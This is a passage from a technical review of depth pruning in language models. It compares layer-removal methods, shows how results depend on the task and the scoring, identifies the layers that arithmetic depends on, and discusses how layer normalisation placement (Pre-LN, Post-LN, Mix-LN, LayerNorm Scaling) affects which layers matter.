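The term "silent" may also mislead. The logit lens detects only what the output table can already translate into tokens, and an early layer may represent the answer in a form that later layers have not yet converted. A negative margin therefore does not show that the model lacks the answer at that depth. The method also needs a fixed list of options, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended it to free-form answers.

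### Redundancy depends on what the test measures

ShortGPT gives each layer one score, as if redundancy were a fixed property of the model. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing which layers to remove in two ways, either to increase perplexity on C4 as little as possible or to best preserve the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on common-sense questions. They call the combination of text and objective the calibration configuration. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tried seven search methods for selecting the layers.

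Selecting by perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later part of the stack, whereas selecting by answers removed more scattered ones. The most extreme case was Qwen3 8B with nine layers removed by the simplest search, which ranks layers by the damage from removing each one alone. Average perplexity on three collections of text was 32.4 after selection by perplexity and 54,071 after selection by answers, compared with 15.6 for the intact model. Yet average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was almost the same, at 54.7% and 53.3%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. A shortened model can therefore be nearly useless at predicting text and still choose answers about as well as one that predicts text passably.

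Kim and colleagues changed the text and the objective together, so we can't tell which made the difference. They also ran each search with only one random seed. Their subtitle, *Calibration Matters More Than Search in LLM Depth Pruning*, holds for the pattern of removed layers and for perplexity but not for accuracy. Changing the configuration shifted average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.51 points.

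Some of the same researchers got much more stable results when they chose layers by similarity alone. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sample texts from 32 to 512, changed their length, and took them from either C4 or WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method, LoRP, selected the same seven layers every time in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. This suggests that the objective matters more than the choice between two ordinary English collections, though other kinds of text might still change the result.

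The pattern of similarity between layers also seems to carry over from text to speech. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, applied Gromov and colleagues' method to models that transcribe speech. In these models, one network turns audio into vectors, a small network called a projector converts the vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the transcript. Angular distances in Qwen2.5 7B were almost the same for speech and text, differing by about 0.007 on average. The layers chosen for removal in transcription were an equally good choice for speech translation.

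These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings. Similarity describes a layer's effect on the residual stream, which may vary little between inputs. But whether a user can do without the layer depends on which of the model's abilities they want to keep.

### Different patterns in different model families

The location of similar layers varies between models. Yun and colleagues compared the inputs of every pair of layers. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, strongly similar inputs were mostly found in nearby layers, while in Qwen3 models even distant layers had fairly similar inputs. The average cosine similarity across all pairs was about 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.62 in Qwen3 8B.

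LoRP uses these similarities to sort layers into two, three or four groups, with more groups for models in which similarity is widespread. It first removes the most typical layer of each group, then removes layers from whichever group still has the most similar members. It always keeps the first and last layers. It removed layers 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3 8B.

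For Qwen3 8B, LoRP worked much better than ShortGPT. With seven layers removed and no recovery training, average perplexity was 27.9 for LoRP and 262.7 for ShortGPT, and average accuracy on nine tests was 56.7% for LoRP and 51.5% for ShortGPT. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 57.2% and 57.1%. So in Qwen3, a scattered cut that includes an early layer can be better than a purely late one, although four of the seven layers in the scattered cut came from the last quarter of the stack. Yun and colleagues do not know why the model families differ, but they suggest normalisation, the ratio of depth to width and the training recipe as possible causes.

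Their experiments also show that the damage depends on more than the number of layers removed. One comparison method removes a single contiguous block, chosen by the similarity of the stream at its two ends, much as Gromov and colleagues' method does. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 42.6% after this method removed seven layers but 52.0% after it removed nine, probably because the layers on either side of the larger gap were more compatible. A collapse threshold therefore depends on the selection method and the test as well as the model.

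Moumen and colleagues also found large differences between model families and sizes. They measured what share of its layers each model could lose before its word error rate rose by more than a quarter on any of three sets of recordings. After recovery training, the limit was 43.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 28.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and only 6.3% for Llama 3.2 1B. Without recovery training, errors increased sharply.

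They limited the recovery training to the projector and the feed-forward part of the layer just after the gap. That such limited training worked supports the view that much of the initial damage comes from joining the layers on either side of the gap. However, both parts needed training. When Qwen2.5 7B lost 28.6% of its layers, its error rate on clear speech was 2.36% with both parts trained and 5.93% with only the feed-forward part trained, compared with 2.01% for the intact model.

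### The case against cosine similarity alone

Block Influence and angular distance don't measure changes in a vector's length. If a layer changes the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine is 1 and both measures are zero, although the vector is twice as long. Removing the layer would still change the result, because the same contributions from later layers would rotate the shorter vector more.

In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the size of the change to the score. They measure it as either the average squared difference between a layer's input and output, which emphasizes a few large changes, or the average absolute difference, which does not. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between size and direction. They test values of this weight for each model and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity.

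They compared the method with ShortGPT on Llama 3.1 8B, using eight tests and no recovery training. The intact model had an average accuracy of 62.77%. The table shows average accuracy after layers were removed.

| Layers removed (of 32) | ShortGPT | SimDiff, squared difference | SimDiff, absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.48 | 56.62 | 56.19 |
| 6 | 52.75 | 53.02 | 52.74 |
| 8 | 36.81 | 49.01 | 49.01 |
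| 10 | 39.21 | 43.36 | 43.36 |
| 12 | 38.68 | 38.77 | 41.21 |

Accuracy with ShortGPT collapsed as the number of removed layers rose from six to eight. Yun and colleagues observed a similar fall in the same model, from 57.1% with seven layers removed to 41.3% with nine. SimDiff postponed the collapse, but its advantage was small at the smallest and largest cuts in the table. The closely related Llama 3 8B has 14 layers after its transition to the decisive phase, and ShortGPT failed after removing far fewer, so the depth of the transition is not the only limit on how many layers can be removed.

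Chen and colleagues conclude that neither direction nor size is a reliable guide alone. With the absolute difference, SimDiff did best when size received 60 to 80% of the weight, and it failed badly at 90%. With the squared difference, it did best at about 90%. The evidence is weaker for some other models. Several results listed for Qwen2.5 3B are identical to the last digit to results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which suggests a copying error. Chen and colleagues also tuned the weight on WikiText2 perplexity, so a lower perplexity on that collection is partly to be expected.

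The speech experiments show another problem with using similarity as a guide to removing layers. When Moumen and colleagues used LoRA to adapt Qwen2.5 7B to transcription before removing any layers, the average angular distance across the blocks they would remove fell from 0.35 to 0.32. By Gromov and colleagues' reasoning, those blocks should have become easier to remove. But the share of layers they could remove without raising errors by more than a quarter fell from 28.6% to 17.9%. The adapted model made fewer errors to begin with, so this limit was slightly stricter in absolute terms. Even so, the researchers suspect that adaptation made the layers depend on one another in ways angular distance does not detect.

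## How the result changes with the task and the scoring

Most of the evidence that models can do without their late layers comes from multiple-choice tests, especially MMLU. The two groups that published this evidence in 2024 also ran a few other tests, and the results on some of those were much worse.

Gromov and colleagues wanted to know why removing late layers steadily worsened next-token prediction but left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. They considered two explanations. Late layers might perform more complicated computations, such as reasoning, or a model might need them whenever it writes many tokens before answering. To test these explanations, they removed blocks of layers from Llama 2 70B and evaluated it on three tasks. In GSM8K, the model solved school mathematics problems in writing. In HellaSwag, it chose the most plausible of four endings to a passage, with likelihood scoring.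 The third task was MMLU again, but the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option.

Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as the researchers removed any layers. Scores on MMLU with written reasoning held up about as well as those on ordinary MMLU, so writing many tokens did not by itself make the model more fragile. The researchers took these results as initial evidence that late layers are useful for reasoning.

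Both comparisons have weaknesses. The intact model's MMLU score fell from about 69% to about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning. The model evidently gained little from that text, so errors in it may not have mattered much. HellaSwag is a doubtful test of reasoning because evaluators usually score an ending by the probability of all its words. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts ordinary text, and every cut makes those predictions worse.

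Men and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they removed about a quarter of the layers from four models. Their tests included XSum, which requires a one-sentence summary of a news article.

| Model | XSum, intact | XSum, shortened | MMLU, intact | MMLU, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.40 | 0.67 | 45.39 | 43.96 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 20.82 | 0.04 | 53.87 | 45.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.45 | 17.59 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
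| Baichuan2 13B | 25.02 | 15.14 | 59.50 | 52.11 |

The ShortGPT paper suggests that errors may accumulate in a written answer and that larger models may withstand this better. Reasoning is a less likely explanation for the low XSum score, since a one-sentence summary needs little step-by-step calculation. The number of layers lost cannot be the whole cause either. A rival method that merges similar layers shortened Llama 2 7B by the same amount, and its version scored 15.64 on XSum but only 26.45 on MMLU, which is close to guessing. The ShortGPT version did better on MMLU but worse on XSum, and retraining it on 50 billion tokens raised its XSum score only to 4.89.

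### The same questions under three scoring methods

Comparing MMLU with XSum changes both the task and the scoring. Song and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of these used likelihood scoring. One compared the probabilities of the options, and the other measured how probable each answer was, token by token, as a continuation of the question. In the third, the model wrote freely until it reached a final answer.

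With both kinds of likelihood scoring, the damage came mostly from removing the earliest layers, as in the results described earlier. When the model had to write out its answers, removing middle and late layers also made them worse. The questions required the same knowledge in each case, so a late layer that looks redundant on MMLU may be redundant only for ranking the options.

Song and colleagues attribute the losses to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long texts. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because a written answer also differs from a ranking in other ways. For instance, the model must follow the expected format, or the evaluator may not find its answer.

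The scoring method greatly affects measured accuracy even in undamaged models. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method for 12 models, and measured how much of each model's accuracy survived every variation. On average, 60% survived changes in option order and 40% survived changes in prompt format, but only 31% survived the choice between likelihood and generative scoring. Some of the gap in pruning studies may therefore be due mostly to the scoring method, not the layers.

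Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of the individual weights in Qwen3 8B rather than whole layers, so their results apply to layer removal only by analogy. They asked the model the same factual questions in several languages, using three formats. As a share of the accuracy that each format had to lose, the loss was 0.21 when the model wrote its own answer, 0.10 when it wrote an answer after seeing four candidates, and 0.05 when the evaluator compared the candidates' probabilities.

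On 28.1% of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in writing and by likelihood, the damaged model could still pick out the right answer by likelihood but could no longer write it. In these cases, the first token of the right answer still had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token, but only from 57.0% to 56.3% when they sampled ten answers and checked whether any was right.

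In one example, the intact model dated the discovery of the Azores to around 1427, and the damaged model answered "the 15th century". The evaluation counted the second answer as wrong, although it is only less exact, so strict scoring may account for part of the drop in performance.

Answers like these are only a few words long, so there is little room for a long chain of errors. A damaged model can still do worse when it writes the answer than when it picks from multiple choices, because the first token of the right answer has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, instead of the right answer having to outscore only three other options.

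### Common sense, retrieval and mathematics

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, or 50 on a second measure, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference and occasionally helped. This seems to contradict Gromov and colleagues' finding that any pruning harms HellaSwag, but they removed growing blocks of layers from a 70-billion-parameter model rather than a single layer from a smaller one. Losses too small to notice when one layer is removed can add up over a block. In Men and colleagues' experiments, removing nine layers from Llama 2 7B lowered its HellaSwag score by 18 points.

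In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any other layer left accuracy nearly perfect. In the older Llama 7B, removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 60 points, and removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered it noticeably. Removing single attention heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points each, so no single head was responsible for the whole ability.

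Lad and colleagues showed by deleting layers that losing the first one ruins almost everything a GPT-type model does. A model that cannot process its input will fail at retrieval wherever retrieval normally takes place, so the drop in retrieval after removing the first layer does not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that early layers hold most of the retrieval ability. The results for layers 8 and 10 are more informative, since the model otherwise works without them. Song and colleagues also scored by likelihood, which hides damage to later layers on MMLU.

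The pattern was different for mathematics. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test with likelihood scoring, the losses extended from the early layers into the middle ones, though none exceeded 8 points. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, the losses were far larger. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3 8B lowered the score by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The same layers stood out whether the prompt contained one worked example or four.

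Layer 35 is probably the last of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers. It is the last if the count starts at 0, and Song and colleagues call it the final layer in one passage. But they also call layer 30 of a 32-layer Llama model final, so the label is not conclusive. If layer 35 is the last, its importance on GSM8K is weak evidence about reasoning, because removing the last layer can also damage ordinary text prediction.

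Song and colleagues then removed the attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. A few of these removals each lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, but most made little or no difference. In Llama 2 7B, however, Men and colleagues had removed the last layer's entire attention part with almost no effect on perplexity. The model or the task could explain the difference. Measuring perplexity with the same Qwen heads removed would show whether they matter specifically for mathematics, but Song and colleagues do not report such a test.

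Song and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B also fit poorly with their general conclusion that reasoning relies on deeper layers. On GSM8K, this model was most sensitive to the loss of early and middle layers, with accuracy drops of 60 points or more. The same was true of a version that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model), although it started with a higher score and was slightly less affected by losing late layers. When they replaced one weight matrix in each layer of the distilled model with the original model's, layer after layer, accuracy dropped by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, and later replacements had less effect.

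### A few layers that mathematics depends on

Models that solve mathematics problems well have usually had post-training, which is further training after pretraining to make them more useful. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training changes which layers these models need. They used four versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one distilled from a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They switched off one layer at a time and tested the model on GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

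Only a few layers were critical, apart from the first one or two, without which the models stopped producing coherent text. In the Qwen models the main one was layer 23 of 28, and in the Llama models they were layers 15 and 18 of 32. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60 to 80% of its original level. The same layers stood out in nearly all versions of the models, on both tests and at every level of difficulty. Post-training therefore made the models better at mathematics without changing which layers they depended on.

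TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, had no comparable critical layers, and the largest losses on it were 10 to 30%. The models had to write these answers too, which suggests that writing alone does not make a middle or late layer critical. For two of the Llama versions, the trivia prompt also ended with an instruction to think step by step. However, an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the text, so a model could ramble or contradict itself and still score.

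When asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, the damaged Qwen and Llama models wrote fluently and chose sensible steps but got the arithmetic wrong. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama gave 20 ÷ 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Llama 2 made the same kind of mistake when Sun and colleagues ran its middle layers in parallel.

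Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and feed-forward parts separately. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed to the damage. In Llama's layer 18, nearly all of it came from the feed-forward part.

To explore why the critical layers matter, they grouped the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by how similar their vectors were, and compared the groups at each depth with those after the first layer. The grouping changed most around the critical layers, but with a trivia prompt it hardly changed at any depth. They suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of token to one another, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used only one prompt for each task.

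### Arithmetic and bracket matching

Some of the same researchers examined the errors in more detail in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They removed single layers from instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, XSum and HumanEval+, which requires working code.

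The positions of the critical layers varied with both model and task, and were not confined to the late part of the stack. Some early layers of Qwen and some late layers of Llama could be removed with minimal effect, while removing others caused sharp drops in mathematics or code performance. XSum scores mostly stayed stable, except where removing a layer caused a general breakdown of the text.

A model can fail a written test because it repeats itself endlessly, so Shrestha and colleagues also measured repetition. It explained some failures, such as Qwen's after the removal of layer 2. But around the layers whose removal sharply lowered scores in mathematics and code, Qwen and Llama still produced largely normal text. Mistral repeated itself much more without layer 24, yet its scores held up because it gave a valid answer before it began to ramble.

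They then tested arithmetic without extended writing, using 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". Every correct answer was a single digit and they scored only the first answer token, so the model never had to continue from its own text. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the probability of the correct digit and the share of problems on which that digit ranked first. The losses came at roughly the same layers as those on GSM8K, so part of the damage to written mathematics is damage to arithmetic itself.

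The result was similar for code, where removing certain layers sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets. In one otherwise correct line, the model closed a square bracket with a round one. In Qwen, one of these layers was layer 23, which was also critical for mathematics. That layer may do something that both skills need, or it may do several unrelated things.

### What retraining restores

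Removing one layer is a diagnostic test, but developers who want a faster model remove several layers and retrain it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B. They then trained each shortened model on the intact model's answers to prompts from a dataset, which worked better than training on the dataset's own answers. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept after they removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence and trained it on prompts from Dolci, a general instruction dataset. MBPP+ is a second coding test.

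| Model | Average of seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

As with ShortGPT's results, the multiple-choice scores include points from guessing. Qwen trained on the dataset's own answers, for example, kept about 51% of its MMLU score but only about a quarter of its margin above the score expected from guessing. Even with that correction, the written mathematics and code scores are low.

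Shrestha and colleagues describe summarisation as relatively robust, but this holds only for some models and some choices of which layers to remove. Mistral lost nearly all of its XSum summarisation score but kept more of its mathematics score. When they removed Llama's last layers instead and gave it the same training, it kept 62.8% of its GSM8K score but only 2.9% of its XSum score, so the losses in mathematics and summarisation evidently have different causes.

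The researchers also trained the shortened models for a single task. The intact models wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers used about 54,000 of these to retrain all the weights of the shortened models. Llama's accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

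Shrestha and colleagues present this as an especially favourable test, but other training worked better for two of the models. Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after training on the broader Dolci prompts. Mistral also did better with those prompts, and reached 28.5% when reinforcement learning followed. A shortened Llama can therefore recover beyond 51.5%, and Shrestha and colleagues say they have not shown that full recovery is impossible.

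Much longer training also failed to fully restore performance on math and coding. Nvidia made the public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49.2% and 34.3% of the original scores. On the first-token arithmetic test, the intact model got 58% right and Minitron got 13%, and the extra fine-tuning did not restore the ability.

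Shrestha and colleagues treat this case as only suggestive. Minitron lost twice the share of its layers, and its developers used different methods to choose those layers and train the model. They reported stronger results after further training in mathematics, code and instruction-following, which the public version lacks. Its low scores therefore show that 94 billion tokens of imitation training were not enough in this case, but they do not show that the missing layers were irreplaceable.

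Removing fewer layers did less harm. With only two layers removed, Qwen and Llama kept about 85 to 90% of their original performance and ran 10 to 15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30% faster, but their performance in mathematics and code fell much more.

### Reasoning or long answers?

Answer length does not fully explain a damaged model's errors. Llama, when damaged, failed at arithmetic even when only the first token was scored, and factual recall survived the loss of most layers even when the model wrote its answers.

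Length can still turn a small weakness into a large one. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct solution is

pⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n. With eight steps and p = 0.98, that probability is 85%. If removing a layer lowers p to 0.90, it falls to 43%. The measured loss is then 8 points when single steps are scored and 42 points when whole solutions are scored. A layer can therefore look critical on GSM8K even if it contributes only modestly to each calculation. Real models can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so the formula overstates the effect.

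The claim that late layers perform reasoning is also too broad. Llama's critical layers for mathematics are in the middle of the stack, and some of its late layers are dispensable. Qwen2.5 depends on layer 23, which is late, but Qwen3 also depends on layer 6. In the sample errors, the models chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong, so these errors do not show a failure to plan a solution. The results fit better with the view that a few middle or late layers, at depths that vary by model, carry out operations such as arithmetic that long answers use repeatedly but multiple-choice tests seldom require.

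In the most recent study, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues are cautious about dividing knowledge and reasoning between layers. They trained probes to read the correct option from the residual stream before the model had written anything, using two tests that mainly require knowledge and two that mainly require reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, answers to the knowledge questions became easier to read through the middle and late layers. Answers to the reasoning questions stayed close to chance at every depth in Llama and OLMo. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the prompts used for the two kinds of test.

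Answers to knowledge questions take shape late, which fits poorly with a simple scheme in which early layers supply knowledge and late layers reason. The scheme could still be right, because a model might retrieve a fact early and only later put it into a form that a probe can read. A probe may fail to read the answer to a reasoning question simply because the model has not yet worked it out in writing. Wang and colleagues removed no layers and describe their findings as associations, not causes.

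They also found that such patterns can easily be misleading. Their 24 tests at first differed clearly in the early layers, measured by how many entries of the residual stream were close to zero. When they ended every prompt with the same word, the differences shrank and the order of the tests changed considerably. Much of the pattern had therefore come from how the prompts ended.

One of their results matches the deletion experiments. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes' accuracy in identifying answers to reasoning questions first rose above chance at about layer 20, shortly before the layer its arithmetic depends on. There was no such rise in Llama around layers 15 and 18, so the match may be a coincidence.

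## Training experiments that test why late layers do less

The experiments described so far damaged finished models, so they cannot show whether late layers matter less because of depth itself or because of how developers train the models. To find out, researchers have to train models that differ in one respect and compare their layers. Much of this work concerns layer normalisation, because BERT places it differently from most GPT-type models and also responds differently to the loss of layers.

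### Growth of the residual stream

Before training, each layer of a Pre-LN model adds a vector of about the same length, so the residual stream keeps growing. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far. After l layers the stream has length √l, by Pythagoras' theorem, and the next addition turns it by

arctan(1/√l)

This angle is 45° when l = 1, 27° when l = 4 and 11° when l = 25. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar derivation for random, independent contributions, and adds that a layer would need an output of length about √l to overwrite what is already in the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives that the variance of a Pre-LN model's output grows in proportion to depth.

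The smaller turn alone does not make late layers dispensable. In a model with 25 layers, removing any one layer's vector turns the final sum by the same 12° if the other layers' outputs stay the same. But removing the second layer's vector turns the third layer's input by 45°, while removing the 24th layer's vector turns the 25th layer's input by only 12°. So the growth of the stream makes early deletions worse mainly because they disturb the layers that follow more than late deletions do.

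Trained models differ from this example. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that a model could learn larger weights in its late layers to match the growth of the stream, but that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most developers use, discourages this. Models seem to compensate in part through normalisation. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 published models and found that layer normalisation's learned scales grow with depth, which gives late layers larger inputs.

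Csordás and colleagues also measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. In the idealised example, the ratio falls steeply over the first few layers and then very slowly. Growth of the stream therefore explains a general decline in the ratio, but the sudden drop near the middle must come from something the model learned.

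### What normalisation does to the gradients

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. The computation runs backwards from the output, so the gradient for an early layer has to pass through all the later ones. Li and colleagues compare what happens to it on the way. Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation σ, and to a close approximation it divides small changes by σ too. If F′ describes how attention or the feed-forward part responds to a small change in its input, the response of the whole step is

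Post-LN: (1/σ) × (I + F′)

Pre-LN: I + (1/σ) × F′

where I, as before, passes the change along unaltered.

Post-LN divides everything by σ, including the direct path. If σ is 1.2 at each of the 24 normalisations in a 12-layer model, the gradient that reaches the first layer is about 80 times smaller, unless F′ makes up for the loss. Pre-LN leaves the direct path alone, so early layers get a usable gradient. But σ grows with depth, which shrinks the second term, so late layers come closer to passing their input along unchanged. Li and colleagues measured the gradients of two small models at the start of training and found that they were largest in the late layers under Post-LN and in the early layers under Pre-LN.

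The placement also affects how much of each layer's contribution remains at the output. If the stream in the idealised example is scaled back to length 1 after every addition, as in Post-LN, each new vector turns the stream by 45° at any depth, and each rescaling divides everything already there by √2. After ten more additions, a layer's contribution is 1/32 of its original size. By this reasoning, a Post-LN model should depend most on its late layers.

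### A reversal in BERT and in two matched models

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by removing one layer at a time, without retraining, from Llama 2 7B (Pre-LN) and BERT-large (Post-LN). Removing an early layer from Llama greatly lowered its MMLU score, while removing a late one barely lowered it. Removing an early layer from BERT-large lowered its score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, much less than removing a late one did, and removing layer 2 or 3 slightly improved the score.

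The size of the BERT effect is unclear. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison and describes the loss from removing BERT's late layers as substantial. But it plots that loss on a scale from 0 to −1.0 with no unit, whereas the MMLU losses of three Pre-LN models reach between −20 and −50. The BERT scale could be in percentage points, in which case no layer of BERT-large matters much, or a fraction of all answers, in which case the worst removals could ruin the model.

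Because BERT and Llama differ in more than normalisation, Li and colleagues also trained two 12-layer Llama-type models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. They fine-tuned both, removed layers one at a time, and tested the results on ARC-Easy. In the Post-LN model, removing any one of the first eight layers had little effect, but the last three were critical. In the Pre-LN model, removing a layer after the first usually made almost no difference. The two models had nearly equal perplexities before fine-tuning, 26.95 for Post-LN and 26.78 for Pre-LN, so a failure to learn in one of them cannot explain the difference.

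This is the strongest evidence that normalisation affects which layers matter, because nothing else differed between the models. But it comes from a single pair of very small models. Repeating it at a larger size is difficult because Post-LN training tends to break down. The researchers' Post-LN models with 250 million parameters or more ended with perplexities above 1,400.

### Why BERT's early layers can look dispensable or essential

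The BERT-large result seems to contradict Sajjad and colleagues' finding that dropping BERT's early layers did the most harm. The two experiments differ in at least three ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-large, 24 layers | BERT-base, 12 layers |
| Layers removed at once | one | two, four or six |
| Fine-tuning after removal | no | yes |
| Most harmful removal | late layers | early layers |

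Retraining is probably the main reason for the difference. BERT can answer SQuAD questions only after fine-tuning, which Merchant and colleagues found changes the late layers most. Removing a late layer afterwards discards part of what the model learned about the task and gives the output layer input unlike what it was trained on. Sajjad and colleagues dropped late layers before fine-tuning, so the remaining layers could still learn the task.

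The number of layers lost probably matters as well. A 24-layer model that loses one early layer still has 23, several of which may do similar work, whereas a 12-layer model that loses its first six has to feed raw embeddings into its seventh layer. In line with this, Tamkin and colleagues found that resetting any single layer of BERT-base before fine-tuning made little difference on most tasks, while resetting several could seriously harm performance. A larger model may cope better with losing layers, but there is no obvious reason why size alone should reverse the relative importance of early and late layers.

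Experiments have established each ordering under its own conditions, but the explanation is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by removing the same layers from the same BERT model before and after fine-tuning, first one at a time and then several together.

### Mix-LN

Li and colleagues used their analysis to design Mix-LN, which applies Post-LN to the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN to the rest. The layers above the Post-LN layers should get larger gradients, and because there are only a few Post-LN layers, the gradient should not shrink too much before it reaches the first layer. In a 24-layer model with a billion parameters, Mix-LN reached a perplexity of 18.18, compared with 18.65 for Pre-LN. Models with 71, 130 and 250 million parameters also improved. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing a late layer did more harm with Mix-LN than with Pre-LN, so the late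 layers were more useful.

The best proportion of Post-LN layers lies in a fairly narrow range. The billion-parameter model reached 18.34 with Post-LN in a sixth of its layers, but using Post-LN in half of them raised that to 18.86, which is worse than plain Pre-LN.

The advantage also seemed to carry over to fine-tuning. Across seven tests, the average score of the 250-million-parameter model rose from 36.9% to 41.3%. More than half of that gain came from BoolQ, where the Pre-LN model scored 38.4%, about the same as models whose training had failed. The billion-parameter model's average rose less, from 43.0% to 44.7%.

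Mix-LN has some of Post-LN's instability. To train a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers had to limit Post-LN to 2 of its 32 layers, and they completed only 13,000 steps. In a later experiment with longer training, run by a group that included all three researchers, Mix-LN failed at both 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

### The curse of depth

That later experiment appears in *The Curse of Depth*. Sun, Song and colleagues use this name for the observation that nearly half the layers of modern language models are less effective than expected. They too attribute this to Pre-LN, and propose a simpler remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. This reduces the input to layer 4 to half its usual size and the input to layer 25 to a fifth.

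The table gives perplexities from their comparison, in which models of the same size shared all other settings.

| Parameters | Post-LN | Mix-LN | Pre-LN | Pre-LN with 1/√l scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.95 | 26.07 | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | failed | 21.39 | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | failed | failed | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | failed | failed | 17.02 | 15.71 |

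Scaling also reduced the final loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, scaling made the late layers more important, and the damage from deleting a single layer varied less from layer to layer.

The size of the advantage depends partly on the baseline. Many developers already use scaled initialisation, which means starting training with smaller weights in deep models. With it, the ordinary Pre-LN model with 250 million parameters reached 20.98, which reduces the benefit of 1/√l scaling from 1.57 points to 0.63. In a billion-parameter model built with the OLMo code, however, 1/√l scaling reached 17.28, better than the 19.30 reached with OLMo's own scaled initialisation.

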